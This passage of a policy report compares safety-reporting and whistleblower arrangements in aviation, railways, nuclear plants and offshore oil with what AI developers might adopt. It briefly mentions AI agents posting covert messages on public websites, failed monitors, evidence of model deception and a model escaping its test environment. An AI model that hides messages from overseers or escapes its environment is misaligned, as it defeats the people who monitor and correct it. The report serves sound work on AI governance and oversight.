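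The airlines restored their programmes fairly quickly once the FAA pressed them to. On 28 January 2009, Delta and its union agreed to a revised version modelled on the programme at Northwest, which had just merged with Delta. The FAA publicly urged the other airlines to follow, according to ATC Network's *FAA Welcomes Return of Deltas Aviation Safety Action Program*. In February, American asked its union to restart the programme while talks continued, according to AP's *American Asks Pilots To Restart Safety Program* (2009). The two sides restored it on 27 March, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009). US Airways had its programme back by May. BizJournals' *Comair Reinstates Safety Program* reported that Comair had also reached an agreement. All four airlines were on the FAA's list of participants in January 2011.

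These lapses come closest to testing whether staff will report without a union's guarantee, but they don't settle the question. They show that unions at four airlines would withhold their support if they thought the protection was inadequate, even if safety suffered somewhat. Individual pilots might still have been willing to report, and many probably did, because NASA runs a separate confidential system that is open to everyone in aviation. A union angry about pay may also have refused to renew partly to pressure management.

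The FAA now treats every programme as continuing, so a programme doesn't end if negotiators miss a deadline. Any party can still withdraw at any time and for any reason. In 2009 Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, had defended regular renewal, arguing that trust depends on individuals and must be rebuilt when they change. The FAA's guidance now lets airlines keep their power to discipline employees on independent evidence, which was management's position in the dispute between American and its pilots.

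Courts can also order airlines to release the reports. After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in 2006, killing 49 people, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's ASAP reports because Congress had not passed a law keeping them confidential in such cases. A committee therefore can't promise a pilot that her report will stay out of a lawsuit, even if it can promise that the airline won't punish her.

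### Boeing's company-run channel

Boeing ran its own reporting system for staff, called Speak Up. Congress ordered an independent review of the company's safety culture after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The expert panel reported in February 2024, weeks after a section of another 737 MAX's fuselage blew out in flight. After more than 250 interviews, it found that staff doubted the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation and were unsure which of several channels to use. It also warned that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings, even against engineers who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

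By December 2023, the pilots and mechanics in Boeing's executive flight department already had ASAPs under the FAA's own programme. They could use a channel with an FAA inspector on the committee, while Speak Up reports from the factory went to the company.

Boeing has since promised better confidentiality in Speak Up and more feedback to people who use it. It said it received more than five times as many reports in the first two months of 2024 as in the same period a year earlier. The increase may mean that staff trusted the system more, that the blowout had alarmed them, or that managers had told them to use it. The FAA adopted a rule in 2024 requiring manufacturers to run safety management systems, which must include a confidential way for employees to report.

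Boeing's unions wanted a more direct role. SPEEA, which represents its engineers, sought an ASAP for its own members. The machinists' union asked for a board seat during the 2024 contract talks but did not get one in the contract that ended its strike that November.

### Close calls on the railways

US railways have tried a version that hides the reporter's name from the employer. The Federal Railroad Administration began testing its Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007, and the test eventually covered four sites run by Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. A close call is an event that could have caused an accident but did not, such as a train passing a stop signal on an empty track.

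The worker reports to an outside body, now NASA, whose staff may ask questions before removing identifying details. A team of managers, union members and railway regulators then reviews the case and recommends changes. The railway agrees not to discipline workers for events they report, and the regulator agrees not to penalise them, with exceptions similar to those in the airline programmes.

Early results were encouraging. At one freight site, the number of wagons moved between incidents rose by about 31 percent, and evaluators reported better relations between managers and staff. However, the railways and unions at these sites had volunteered, so they may already have had better relations than most, and other safety work could have contributed to the results.

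After a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, all the largest freight railways promised to join the programme. Talks then stalled over the same disagreement as at American Airlines: the companies wanted to be able to discipline some of the workers who reported, and the unions objected. In January 2024 Norfolk Southern became the first to act on its promise, with a trial for about 1,000 workers at three locations.

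### Which of the conditions AI developers have

ASAP depends on a regulator that can punish the person reporting. A pilot who reports gives up some privacy and in return keeps her licence. AI researchers need no licence, so a regulator has nothing comparable to offer them. They mainly fear losing their jobs and shares, and US labour law protects their collective action only in limited circumstances, so the promise not to punish them would have to come from their employer. Regulators could still give the developer a reason to take part, such as a lower fine for problems it discloses early. The FAA has a similar arrangement for airlines.

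The committee also needs standards that its members accept. The airline, union and regulator can all tell that a plane at 10,400 feet is above 10,000, but researchers disagree about how much evidence of deception makes a model unsafe to release. California does, however, require the largest AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a committee could establish whether a team had skipped a required test, though it would find it much harder to judge whether the test was good enough.

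AI development produces many minor events, such as the covert messages that OpenAI's agents posted on public websites. A joint committee could gather reports of failed monitors and missed tests, and companies could compare these reports without publishing model designs. Release decisions are rarer and involve far more money, and a committee with ASAP's powers could only recommend delaying a release.

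AI developers don't yet have recognised unions, though Google DeepMind might soon be the first to have one. A joint committee may still be possible without a union. The FAA accepts programmes without unions, and staff could elect a representative for this purpose alone. An outside evaluator such as METR could take the inspector's seat, although it could not overrule the company on an apparent violation, as the FAA can.

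Such a committee would be most useful to someone who had made an honest mistake. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Under rules like ASAP's, an OpenAI manager, a staff representative and an outsider would have reviewed her account together, and if they had accepted it, the company could not have used her own report to dismiss her. The rules exclude intentional violations, so they would not protect an employee who deliberately took confidential test results to a journalist, however dangerous the model was.

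## Employee panels and mediation councils at nuclear sites

In October 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the operator of the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut to fix its treatment of employees who raised safety concerns before it restarted any of its three reactors. The operator had to comply, whereas an airline can withdraw from its joint reporting programme whenever it likes. An outside monitor oversaw the work at Millstone, and a panel of employees had a say in whether the plant was ready.

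### Why the regulator stepped in at Millstone

Over the previous decade the NRC had received an average of 42 complaints a year about Millstone, which suggested that staff did not trust the company to deal with their concerns. The operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, had known about the problem for years. In 1991 one of its task groups blamed a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. In January 1996 an internal review found that management tended to punish people who raised safety concerns, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996).

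An NRC investigation file describes an employee, whose name is redacted, who objected to the company's handling of spent fuel. He wrote to an executive that he was not satisfied with the answers and might go to the NRC, which he later did. The NRC identified potential violations in one reactor's refuelling and spent fuel cooling in autumn 1995, so concerns on that subject had some basis. An advisory council reporting to the State of Connecticut criticised both the NRC and the company for responding too slowly to employees.

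By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were shut, two of them because of faults in safety equipment. The NRC saw a connection between the equipment faults and the treatment of staff, because inspectors were now finding so many deficiencies that it appeared some employees had been reluctant to report them.

The NRC also proposed a $2.1 million fine, its largest at the time, partly for discrimination against employees, according to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*. But the ban on restarting the reactors probably put more pressure on the company, because they earned nothing while they were shut.

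### The outside monitor

The order required the company to hire an independent organisation to monitor how the company handled employees' concerns. The monitor's staff could go anywhere on the site and could investigate claims of harassment themselves. They reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least once a quarter. The company had to answer every recommendation. AI developers, by contrast, can redact parts of what their on-site evaluators publish.

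The company proposed a firm called Little Harbor Consultants. Before approving it, the NRC interviewed each team member and asked for sworn statements that they had no financial ties to the company. The firm's contract also barred it from working at the parent company's plants for 12 months after the oversight ended, which reduced its incentive to write a flattering report.

Little Harbor was not meant to replace the ordinary reporting channels. If an employee brought it a safety concern, it had to encourage them to report it to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. If they would do neither, Little Harbor passed the concern to the NRC. It could withhold the employee's name from most people, but not from the NRC.

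### A panel drawn from the workforce

A volunteer task force that included contractors and union representatives came up with the idea for the Employee Concerns Oversight Panel. Callan (1998) described it to the NRC's commissioners in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*. The panel had a chairperson, three employees eligible for overtime pay, two professional staff who supervised nobody, two supervisors, two consultants and some alternates. Members volunteered for about 16 months, and colleagues do not seem to have elected them.

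The panel mainly oversaw the company's employee concerns programme, the office that investigated complaints. It also reviewed retaliation cases and dismissals, and surveyed about 300 people every quarter. After a controversial event, it could run a quick extra survey to see whether people had become afraid to speak. It reported to the head of the nuclear business, and its reports also went to a committee of the company's board. The panel also had to approve the restart, although the NRC's commissioners made the final decision.

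At first the panel achieved little, because most members served part-time. The NRC judged that it did not begin to work properly until October 1997, when enough members were serving full-time. An AI developer that set up a similar panel would presumably have to release some researchers from their normal work.

The company made another mistake in summer 1997, when it took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. It then decided the action was wrong and reversed it. In response, it created an Executive Review Board of four managers to review any proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal before it took effect. The employee panel's chair also attended. Managers still made the decision, but they first had to explain it to people outside the employee's department.

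### What Millstone had to show before restarting

The company adopted four tests for restart. It had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that managers resolved them, that the concerns programme dealt with whatever managers did not, and that managers could identify and fix departments where people were afraid to speak.

Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in summer 1997 and 298 in February 1998, from every department. It graded the company on a scale from red to green, and by April 1998 it considered all four results good enough for restart. It reported that 88 percent of the people it had contacted would use the concerns programme again.

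The number of concerns was harder to interpret. These are the counts as of April 1998:

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Of these, substantiated | 53 (55%) | 109 (55%) |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Substantiated, of those the NRC had closed | 14 of 50 (28%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

As with Boeing's Speak Up reports, a rise in complaints could be a good or a bad sign. At Millstone, complaints to the company doubled while complaints to the NRC barely changed, which the NRC took as a sign that employees were willing to use the company's own channels. The share of complaints the company upheld stayed at 55 percent, when it should have fallen if the extra complaints had been mostly groundless. However, the company was judging complaints about itself, and these covered everything from nuclear safety to sexual harassment. NRC staff reviewed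 18 files and found that the evidence supported the conclusions.

The number of departments on the company's list of trouble spots fell from 33 to nine, but this measure also became less useful because the company had stopped adding departments whose problems it caught early.

Callan's paper doesn't give the number of retaliation complaints that were upheld, which would have been the most direct measure of whether employees were safer. Little Harbor said only that the retaliation complaints reaching the programme were becoming less serious.

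The employee panel rated the company satisfactory on all four tests in April 1998. The commissioners authorised the restart of Unit 3 in June, more than two years after it had shut down.

Travers (1999) reports in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* that by August 1998 the panel had more work than it could handle. The company narrowed the panel's charter and planned to move its staff surveys, which were among its most valuable work, to a department run by management.

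In January 1999 the NRC's staff recommended ending the order, while acknowledging "some fragility" in the new arrangements. The NRC did not expect to announce any penalty over the valve contractors until the commissioners had dealt with the recommendation. One commissioner who voted to end the order relied partly on the company's plans for further outside audits, according to the NRC (1999). The company wanted Little Harbor to do them, which meant lifting the 12-month ban on further work. A monitor that can expect more work from a company has more reason to please it, but some local residents wanted the firm to stay, and the NRC's staff did not object.

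### How Hanford's council handled a case

The Hanford site in Washington State made material for nuclear weapons, and contractors now clean it up for the US Department of Energy. Government Executive's *Healing Hanford* (1999) cites an estimate that more than 100 whistleblower cases there were unresolved by 1994, many over a decade old. That year, contractors, whistleblower advocates and government agencies set up the Hanford Joint Council to settle serious concerns by consensus. It closed in 2003, and the Hanford Concerns Council later took over the work.

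*Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems* (Brock, 2013) gives the fullest account of how the councils worked. Brock was the founding chair, so he is well informed but not neutral.

A Hanford technician might report that vapours from the waste tanks are making her crew ill, then ask the council for help because her supervisor is preparing to dismiss her. The council first checks that her case concerns health, safety or the environment, and that the usual channels are unlikely to solve it. If it accepts the case, she and the company sign an agreement to keep the matter confidential and pause any related legal proceedings. She keeps her right to sue and can leave the process at any time.

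The council then tries to stop the dispute from getting worse. It can have the dismissal or a pending appraisal postponed, or arrange a temporary transfer. An advocate on the council usually speaks to the employee at least once a week. A court may eventually compensate a worker who has been dismissed, but postponing the dismissal lets her keep her salary and place in the team while others examine the problem. At an AI developer, a postponement would also let her shares continue to vest.

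A small group then investigates by interviewing witnesses and reading the records. It includes at least one company manager, one advocate and one neutral member, none of whom has been involved in the dispute. If the group needs a technical expert, all sides choose one together, which avoids the usual contest between the company's expert and the employee's.

The group takes its findings to the full council. Under the successor's rules, the council normally has three company managers, three advocates, three neutral members and a neutral chair. All of them must agree on a recommendation, which might combine better air monitoring with a corrected appraisal and a return to work. Few settlements include money. If the council finds a breach of the law, someone must still report it to the authorities.

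The recommendation goes directly to the company's president, who has promised in advance to accept it except in rare circumstances. The technician can refuse it, though no employee had done so by 2013. Three of the company's own managers must already have agreed to the recommendation, which limits what the company gives up by this promise. But the supervisor who wanted to dismiss her, and the lawyers who would defend him, can no longer control the response.

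After the settlement, the company often assigns a colleague to help the employee and her managers work together again. Brock says that most employees return to productive work, but that a few relationships have later broken down, often after a change of management.

### The councils' record

Nearly 100 employees contacted the first council, which took on 40 cases and resolved all of them, according to the University of Washington. By 2013 the council system had received about 140 cases, accepted about half, and resolved all of those.

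This record is good, but it doesn't mean that everyone who asked for help received it. The council could turn down cases it lacked the authority or tools to settle, though it wasn't choosing easy ones, since it accepted only disputes that other channels were expected to fail to resolve. A case counted as resolved when the employee and the company accepted the recommendation, even if the hazard remained.

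The dispute over tank vapours shows the difference. In 2010 the council published an independent review of the problem, and Brock writes that the contractor's response effectively ended years of conflict. But in a 2012 meeting summary from the Hanford Advisory Board, someone asked what had been done apart from making an exhaust stack taller. The dispute evidently outlasted the review, because a settlement over the vapours now runs until February 2028, according to Hanford Challenge's *Press Releases*. (Hanford Challenge is a group that supports whistleblowers at the site.)

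The first council spent an average of $62,000 per case, while its closing report estimated that most federal whistleblower cases cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. One well-known Hanford dispute cost far more. Walter Tamosaitis, a manager on the site's waste treatment plant, lost his post after raising concerns about its design in 2010. His concerns led to a halt in construction of a key part of the plant. The contractor URS settled with him for $4.1 million in 2015 (King, 2015, *Hanford Whistleblower Gets $4.1 Million in Settlement Deal*).

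That sum would have paid for about 66 council cases, although comparing an average with one of the most expensive disputes exaggerates the saving. The government also covered part of the contractors' legal costs, which gave them less reason to settle early. KING 5's *Dept. of Energy helps Hanford contractors fight whistleblowers* (2013) reports that the government had contributed more than $1 million in the Tamosaitis case.

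The councils did not end retaliation at Hanford. In 1996 the US energy secretary was not satisfied with the reasons for laying off three whistleblowers and suggested that the council look into the layoffs, according to The Spokesman-Review's *O’Leary Questions 3 Layoffs*. In 2011 the contractor that ran the waste tanks fired Shelly Doss, an environmental specialist, for raising safety concerns, even though it had adopted most of the council's advice on vapours. The Daily Herald's *Hanford whistleblower settles with contractor* reports that federal officials ordered the company to rehire her and pay more than $220,000, and the two sides later settled.

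The first council also depended on companies that were free to withdraw. Middle managers sometimes revealed the names of employees who had come forward, and legal reviews delayed cases. The companies went through six chief executives while the council existed, so it repeatedly had to win over someone new. In March 2003 the contractor Fluor Hanford withdrew, saying it would invest in its own safety efforts instead. The council lost its corporate funding and closed, although it had resolved every case it accepted. Going by Brock's dates, workers then had no council for about two years. The successor could help only people at companies that had joined.

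### Formal disagreement inside the regulator

The NRC also has formal procedures for safety disagreements among its own staff. It expects employees to talk to their supervisor first. Someone who objects to a draft document can refuse to endorse it, which the NRC calls a *non-concurrence*. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a *differing professional opinion*, a written statement of why they think a decision, policy or practice is wrong.

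Unlike a complaint of misconduct, a differing professional opinion doesn't have to accuse anyone of breaking a rule, so it is well suited to technical judgements, such as whether a reactor can run safely with a broken part. In one case, a reactor lost one of its emergency diesel generators. Its licence allowed it to run for 10 days in that condition, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC agreed, and some of its staff filed differing professional opinions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*.

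The agency forms a panel to review each opinion, and the person who filed it can nominate one of the members. The panel investigates and writes a report, but a senior manager makes the decision. In the generator case, that manager was the director of the office that oversees reactors. In 2008 an earlier director of the same office, Eric Leeds, appointed three people to review an objection to how the NRC was closing a long-standing reactor safety issue (Leeds 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). The person who filed the objection appealed in 2009 to the executive director for operations, the agency's top staff official.

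A panel that has to write down its reasons should be fairly good at telling sound concerns from unsound ones. But a manager who decides whether their own office was wrong has a conflict of interest. The NRC (2023) has since let deputies make these decisions too and added a faster process, but neither change gives the final say to someone outside management.

It is unclear how often people who file opinions prevail. A success rate could also mislead, because a manager can reject the main argument and still adopt some of the panel's suggestions.

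Among surveyed Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who had objected, about three-quarters said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work, and 25 percent thought they had missed a promotion, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These are self-reports, but the agency's inspector general confirmed several of the claims about reviews.

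The NRC studied reprisals against dissenting staff again in 2018. The study's author, Renee Pedersen, had managed the dissent procedures for many years (Lochbaum, 2018, *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). Every respondent believed that they had suffered for dissenting, according to The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky*. Staff with a grievance were probably more likely to take part, so this doesn't show that every dissenter suffers. In June 2025, former NRC commissioners, managers and staff were still discussing how to improve the procedure, at a workshop described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

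### Compulsion, contract and restraint

The NRC's order worked at Millstone, even though the company had ignored its own reviews for years, because the reactors would stay shut if managers abandoned their reforms. But the order was temporary, and once the plant was running, the company had more freedom to shrink the employee panel and choose its own auditors.

Unlike the order, the agreement behind Hanford's council let it look for a solution that suited a particular employee and manager, with less pressure on either to prove the other at fault. Companies had to accept the council's recommendations while they took part, but the agreement did not stop them from leaving.

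The NRC's dissent procedure has lasted longest, probably because it requires managers to give up so little. They must read and answer each objection, but they keep the decision. Staff who file objections therefore depend on those same managers not to penalize them at the next appraisal. Safety committees appointed by AI developers have the same weakness when staff bring them a concern about a launch that management wants.

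Critics can fairly object that reforms like these come only after serious retaliation. Millstone's operator had a report on its problems five years before the order, and Hanford's council followed years of damaging disputes. The workers who suffered in those years benefited little from the reforms. This objection applies less to the NRC's procedure, since much of the evidence of mistreatment comes from people who had already used it.

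The late start also makes the results harder to judge. Relations between staff and management at Millstone were very bad when the reforms began, and almost any new management would probably have improved them. An AI developer that adopted a Hanford-style agreement before a scandal would have less improvement to report, but its staff would be protected when they first needed it. No regulator can yet keep an American developer's models offline until the developer shows that its employees are willing to raise concerns, so for now a developer would have to adopt such an agreement voluntarily.

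## Elected safety representatives in offshore oil, mines and factories

In July 1988 a gas leak set fire to Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. They were 165 platform workers and two seafarers who had come to help, according to the offshore workers' union RMT (2023). Workers had restarted a pump without knowing that a safety valve on another deck was missing and that the disc in its place leaked. Britain has since required offshore operators to let their workers elect safety representatives. Oil companies can't opt out of this system the way companies could leave Hanford's council.

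### What the Cullen inquiry said about workers

In 1980 an official committee recommended a safety committee on every offshore installation. Whyte, Tombs and Smith (1995), in *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"*, write that the parties then met three times in almost eight years without deciding anything. They disagreed about unions, because rules made in 1977 let recognised unions appoint safety representatives onshore and the oil operators' association did not want the same rules offshore. Days after the Piper Alpha fire, the government promised a new system within a year. The system came into force in September 1989 and did not let unions appoint representatives.

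Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. He made 106 recommendations, which the government accepted, according to Hansard (1990). Most concerned management, equipment and evacuation, but he also wanted companies and the regulator to involve the workforce in safety. He recommended that the law protect safety representatives from victimisation and that operators pay for their training.

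*Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* (Whyte, 1999) reports that a union official told Cullen that workers kept quiet about safety issues that might embarrass management. Their main fear was "NRB", or "not required back". A contractor who had annoyed a manager would finish his trip, fly home and never be offered another. Cullen accepted that union appointment could help representatives resist such pressure, but he did not recommend it.

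### How the offshore system works

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* require the platform's manager to divide the workforce into constituencies of three to 40 people, by area, type of work or employer. A platform with 150 workers therefore needs at least four. Constituencies include contractors, who make up 70 to 80 percent of the industry's workforce. Whether or not a union is present, each constituency can elect one representative for two years, by secret ballot if more than one person stands.

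If an electrician tells her representative that a gas alarm keeps failing, he can investigate her complaint and read the platform's legally required safety records. He can inspect the alarm after giving written notice, provided he hasn't inspected that part of the platform in the past three months. He can also inspect after a serious accident. His employer must give him paid time off for all this.

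An elected safety representative can take his findings to the manager or to the safety committee, which must meet at least every three months. The manager chairs the committee, management can appoint one other member, and every elected representative has a seat. The representatives are usually in the majority, but the committee can only make recommendations.

If two representatives believe there is an imminent risk of serious injury, the manager must send a written report to a government inspector, and the representatives can write to the inspector themselves. Requiring two people is a simple way to filter out one person's misjudgement. But work can continue unless the manager or inspector stops it.

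The 1989 regulations did not protect representatives from dismissal. A representative also loses the position under them if his employment ends or he is away from the platform for 12 weeks, so a company could remove a troublesome one by transferring him. Parliament added protection against dismissal in 1992, but according to Whyte it covered only workers with two years' service. The Employment Rights Act 1996 then let any employee dismissed for raising a safety concern go to a tribunal. But a tribunal can act only after the worker has lost the job, and a contractor who isn't called back may struggle to prove he was dismissed.

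### Union appointment onshore and Norway's right to stop work

Under the 1977 onshore rules, a recognised union appoints representatives from the employees. They have similar powers to inspect and investigate, and any two of them can require the employer to set up a safety committee. Through the union, they can also get training, technical advice and legal help from people their employer doesn't pay.

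The 1977 rules apply only in workplaces with a recognised union. Since 1996, British employers have also had to consult other staff about safety, either directly or through elected representatives, who have no legal right to inspect. Unless their unions win recognition, researchers at Google DeepMind in London are covered only by this second duty, which gives them weaker representation than oil workers without a union have.

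Norwegian safety representatives can stop dangerous work, a power that neither British system includes. The law, reproduced in the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, allows this if employees' life or health is in immediate danger and there is no other way to avert it. The manager doesn't have to agree. The representative must report the halt without delay and can stop only as much work as the danger requires. Work resumes when the employer has removed the danger or the inspectorate allows it.

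A safety representative who halts work is not liable for what the halt costs the company. Without that rule, few people would risk stopping an oil platform on their own judgement. The right to halt work also exists in research workplaces, and NTNU's *Safety representative* explains it to staff at one of Norway's largest universities.

### Offshore representatives without a union behind them

Researchers at Aberdeen University surveyed offshore representatives in the early 1990s. Whyte reports that 47.7 percent had feared victimisation, 55.8 percent believed that management victimised representatives, and 16.6 percent admitted avoiding an issue out of fear. The industry nevertheless cited the study as proof that the system worked. The survey supports that view to some extent, since about five in six representatives did not report holding back. But like the survey of US federal employees, it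 would have missed most representatives who had already lost their jobs.

Whyte and colleagues interviewed a small group of offshore workers, who all said that representatives could not safely raise certain issues in committee. These tended to be issues that might slow production. One former representative said that if he complained that a welder's equipment was not earthed, the company would fix it and take the credit. If he demanded that the company follow the rules on hazardous substances during a major job, it would refuse and he would not be back. In a committee like that, whether a concern is addressed depends on how much it costs to fix, and serious hazards are often expensive to fix.

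Another representative objected when a crew lifted heavy equipment with winches built to lift one person at a time. The manager told him to "stick it or quit". He asked for a transfer, and two days later, onshore, he learned that he was not required back. Two known trade unionists said that managers had kept them from standing for election. One was still waiting for a nomination form when the vote took place.

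Some representatives got results. A group of drillers asked theirs to object to a new schedule of three weeks on the platform and three off, because they could not work safely after two weeks. The manager let them keep their old shifts. But on another platform, the operator asked workers about reducing the number of support boats, and they unanimously opposed it. The operator reduced the number anyway, arguing that fewer boats meant fewer collisions.

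Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that so few interviews cannot represent the whole industry. The interviews also can't show how much a union would have helped, because there was no platform with representatives appointed under the onshore rules to compare against.

One case in Whyte's thesis suggests that union help has limits. A senior electrician refused to certify drilling systems that he thought were not ready, so a junior colleague with a less secure contract signed instead, under pressure from management. The electrician complained to the platform manager, his employer and eventually the regulator. After he went to the press, his employer dismissed him. A union official represented him, and the company settled for £20,000 the day before the tribunal hearing, but he did not get his job back. Less than a month after his dismissal, a gas leak forced everyone off the platform. The leak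 suggests that the platform had serious problems, though it doesn't prove that he was right about the electrical systems.

*Play your part!*, a guide from the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a more encouraging example. A crew stopped a pressure test because other contractors kept crossing the safety barriers, and both their employer and the platform's operator backed them. The guide is meant to encourage this kind of behaviour, so its examples illustrate good practice but don't show how common it is.

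SHP's *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011) reports that the HSE inspected 41 installations in 2010 and found most were complying with the 1989 regulations. The TUC, Britain's federation of unions, reported the same results less favourably. Eighteen installations complied only partly and received formal letters. Inspectors were satisfied with the other 23 but still gave advice at 16 of them, leaving seven that received none. Inspectors may not discover that committee members are afraid to speak, though they can easily check whether the committee meets every three months.

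Energy Voice's *New guidelines to give North Sea safety reps purpose and direction* reports that the industry body Step Change in Safety said in 2019 that some representatives still felt isolated and feared reprisals, though it credited representatives with a vital role in preventing accidents.

### Safety committees and injuries in British factories

Injuries are easier to count than warnings, so researchers can test whether workplaces with safety committees or unions are safer. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used data on 432 private manufacturing workplaces from a 1990 government survey. They compared workplaces where management handled safety alone with those with various kinds of committee, allowing for size, industry, region and the make-up of the workforce.

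Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to reproduce the results from the same survey. The table gives both sets of estimates for committees that dealt only with health and safety.

| Estimated injuries per 1,000 employees | Reilly and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
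| Committee, unions choose all staff members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The original estimates suggest that a committee with union-chosen members cuts injuries by more than half. British regulators repeated this figure for years, and the TUC's *The Union Effect* also relies on the study. But committees without union-chosen members did almost as well, so even the original results are stronger evidence for the benefit of having a committee than for the benefit of having a union.

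The study's main weakness is that it used 42 variables to explain injuries at only 432 workplaces. Some categories were tiny, including one industry with four workplaces. When Nichols and colleagues sorted a few workplaces slightly differently, the large benefit of committees nearly disappeared. They concluded that the evidence supports only the general claim that companies should not leave safety to management alone.

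Comparisons like this are also subject to selection bias. Litwin (2000), in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, found that unions tend to form in accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. A dangerous factory with a union might therefore have more accidents than a safe office without one, even if the union has prevented many.

### Fewer deaths but more minor injuries in coal mines

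*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) uses much more data. It compares union and non-union underground coal mines across the United States from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as size, geology and mining method. Union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths (95 percent confidence intervals). The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare.

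Yet union mines reported more injuries overall. Morantz's explanation is that miners and managers can leave a sprained wrist out of the records but can hardly hide a death. For example, a non-union mine that has 100 minor injuries a year and records half of them would report 50, while a union mine that has 80 and records 70 percent would report 56. The union mine would report 12 percent more injuries although it had 20 percent fewer. Millstone's rising complaints were hard to interpret for the same reason.

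The main weakness is that union mines may differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture, such as the quality of their managers. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no benefit, or even more injuries at union mines. Morantz attributes this partly to poor records and partly to the bitter strikes of the period, which may have left unions less able to improve safety.

The miners' main union also had a contract with a large group of coal companies that gave local safety committees an unusually strong power: in extreme cases, they could shut down hazardous sections of a mine. This may have helped save lives, but the study compares union mines with non-union mines, so it can't separate the effect of that power from the effects of training, inspections or anything else the union did.

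### Close union elections

Researchers can get around the selection problem by comparing workplaces that narrowly voted for a union with workplaces that narrowly rejected one, a method called regression discontinuity. If 100 people vote, a union with 51 votes wins and a union with 49 loses, but the two workplaces were probably much alike before the vote. Any large difference that appears later is therefore likely to come from the union. The method works only if neither side can manipulate a close result, for instance by getting a few ballots thrown out.

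Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, used data on American union elections and federal safety inspections since 1985 to compare workplaces where the union narrowly won with those where it narrowly lost. Workplaces where the union narrowly won had more inspections, and a labour representative was present at a larger share of them. An earlier version, Sojourner and Yang (2015), also reports that inspectors cited more violations and imposed more penalties at these workplaces.

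This is good evidence that a union helps workers' concerns reach someone with authority, but it doesn't show that workplaces became safer. Inspectors may cite more violations because an employee shows them where to look. In *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety* (2014), Sojourner found no clear effect on deaths. Either unions made little difference or deaths were too rare and too poorly measured to reveal a difference. The results also come from closely contested elections, and a union that wins 90 percent of the vote may have more influence.

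### What an AI developer could borrow

The workers on Piper Alpha lived on the platform that endangered them. Most safety concerns at AI developers are about harm to the public, and the researcher who tests a model is usually in no more danger from it than anyone else. Norway's law would let a safety representative stop an experiment that might poison laboratory staff, but it would not let them stop the release of a model that might help someone outside the company make the same poison.

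Several of the offshore powers would still make sense at an AI developer because they don't require the representative to be in danger. An elected representative could read test results and incident reports, investigate a colleague's complaint about a skipped test, and examine the records after a model escapes its test environment. Paid time for this work would matter as much as it did at Millstone, where the employee panel achieved little until enough of its members worked on it full-time.

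Access to information would cause the most argument. The offshore rules let a company withhold information if releasing it would seriously damage the business for reasons unrelated to workers' safety. An AI developer could try to use a similar exception for almost anything about an unreleased model. But the representative would be an employee with a duty of confidentiality, and many of her colleagues would already have seen the same information. A written right to see it would also protect her from a later accusation that she should not have looked.

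A power to stop work would need more redesign. Immediate danger to employees is a fairly narrow criterion, but "danger to the public" could cover nearly any decision about a powerful model. The company could instead let two representatives pause a release if a test required by its published safety framework had not been done. Someone would then have to decide quickly whether the release could go ahead. In Norway, the inspectorate makes this kind of decision. No American regulator has a comparable role for AI, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can already halt a release.

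Staff at DeepMind also want an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. British law already protects some refusals on safety grounds. The 1996 Act covers steps employees take to protect themselves or "other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the customers of a restaurant whose chef had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. A researcher who refused to help release a model could try the same argument, but would have trouble showing that the danger was imminent if the harm depended on what an unknown user might do months later.

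Elections are the hardest part of this system to transfer to AI developers. Offshore workers have a strong reason to elect someone who will complain about a broken gas alarm, because a fire could kill them. Employees of an AI developer often own shares that could lose value if a launch is delayed, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote. The employees could reasonably elect a representative who cares about their workload and job security, then replace her if she keeps delaying releases.

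## Speak-up guardians in the English health service

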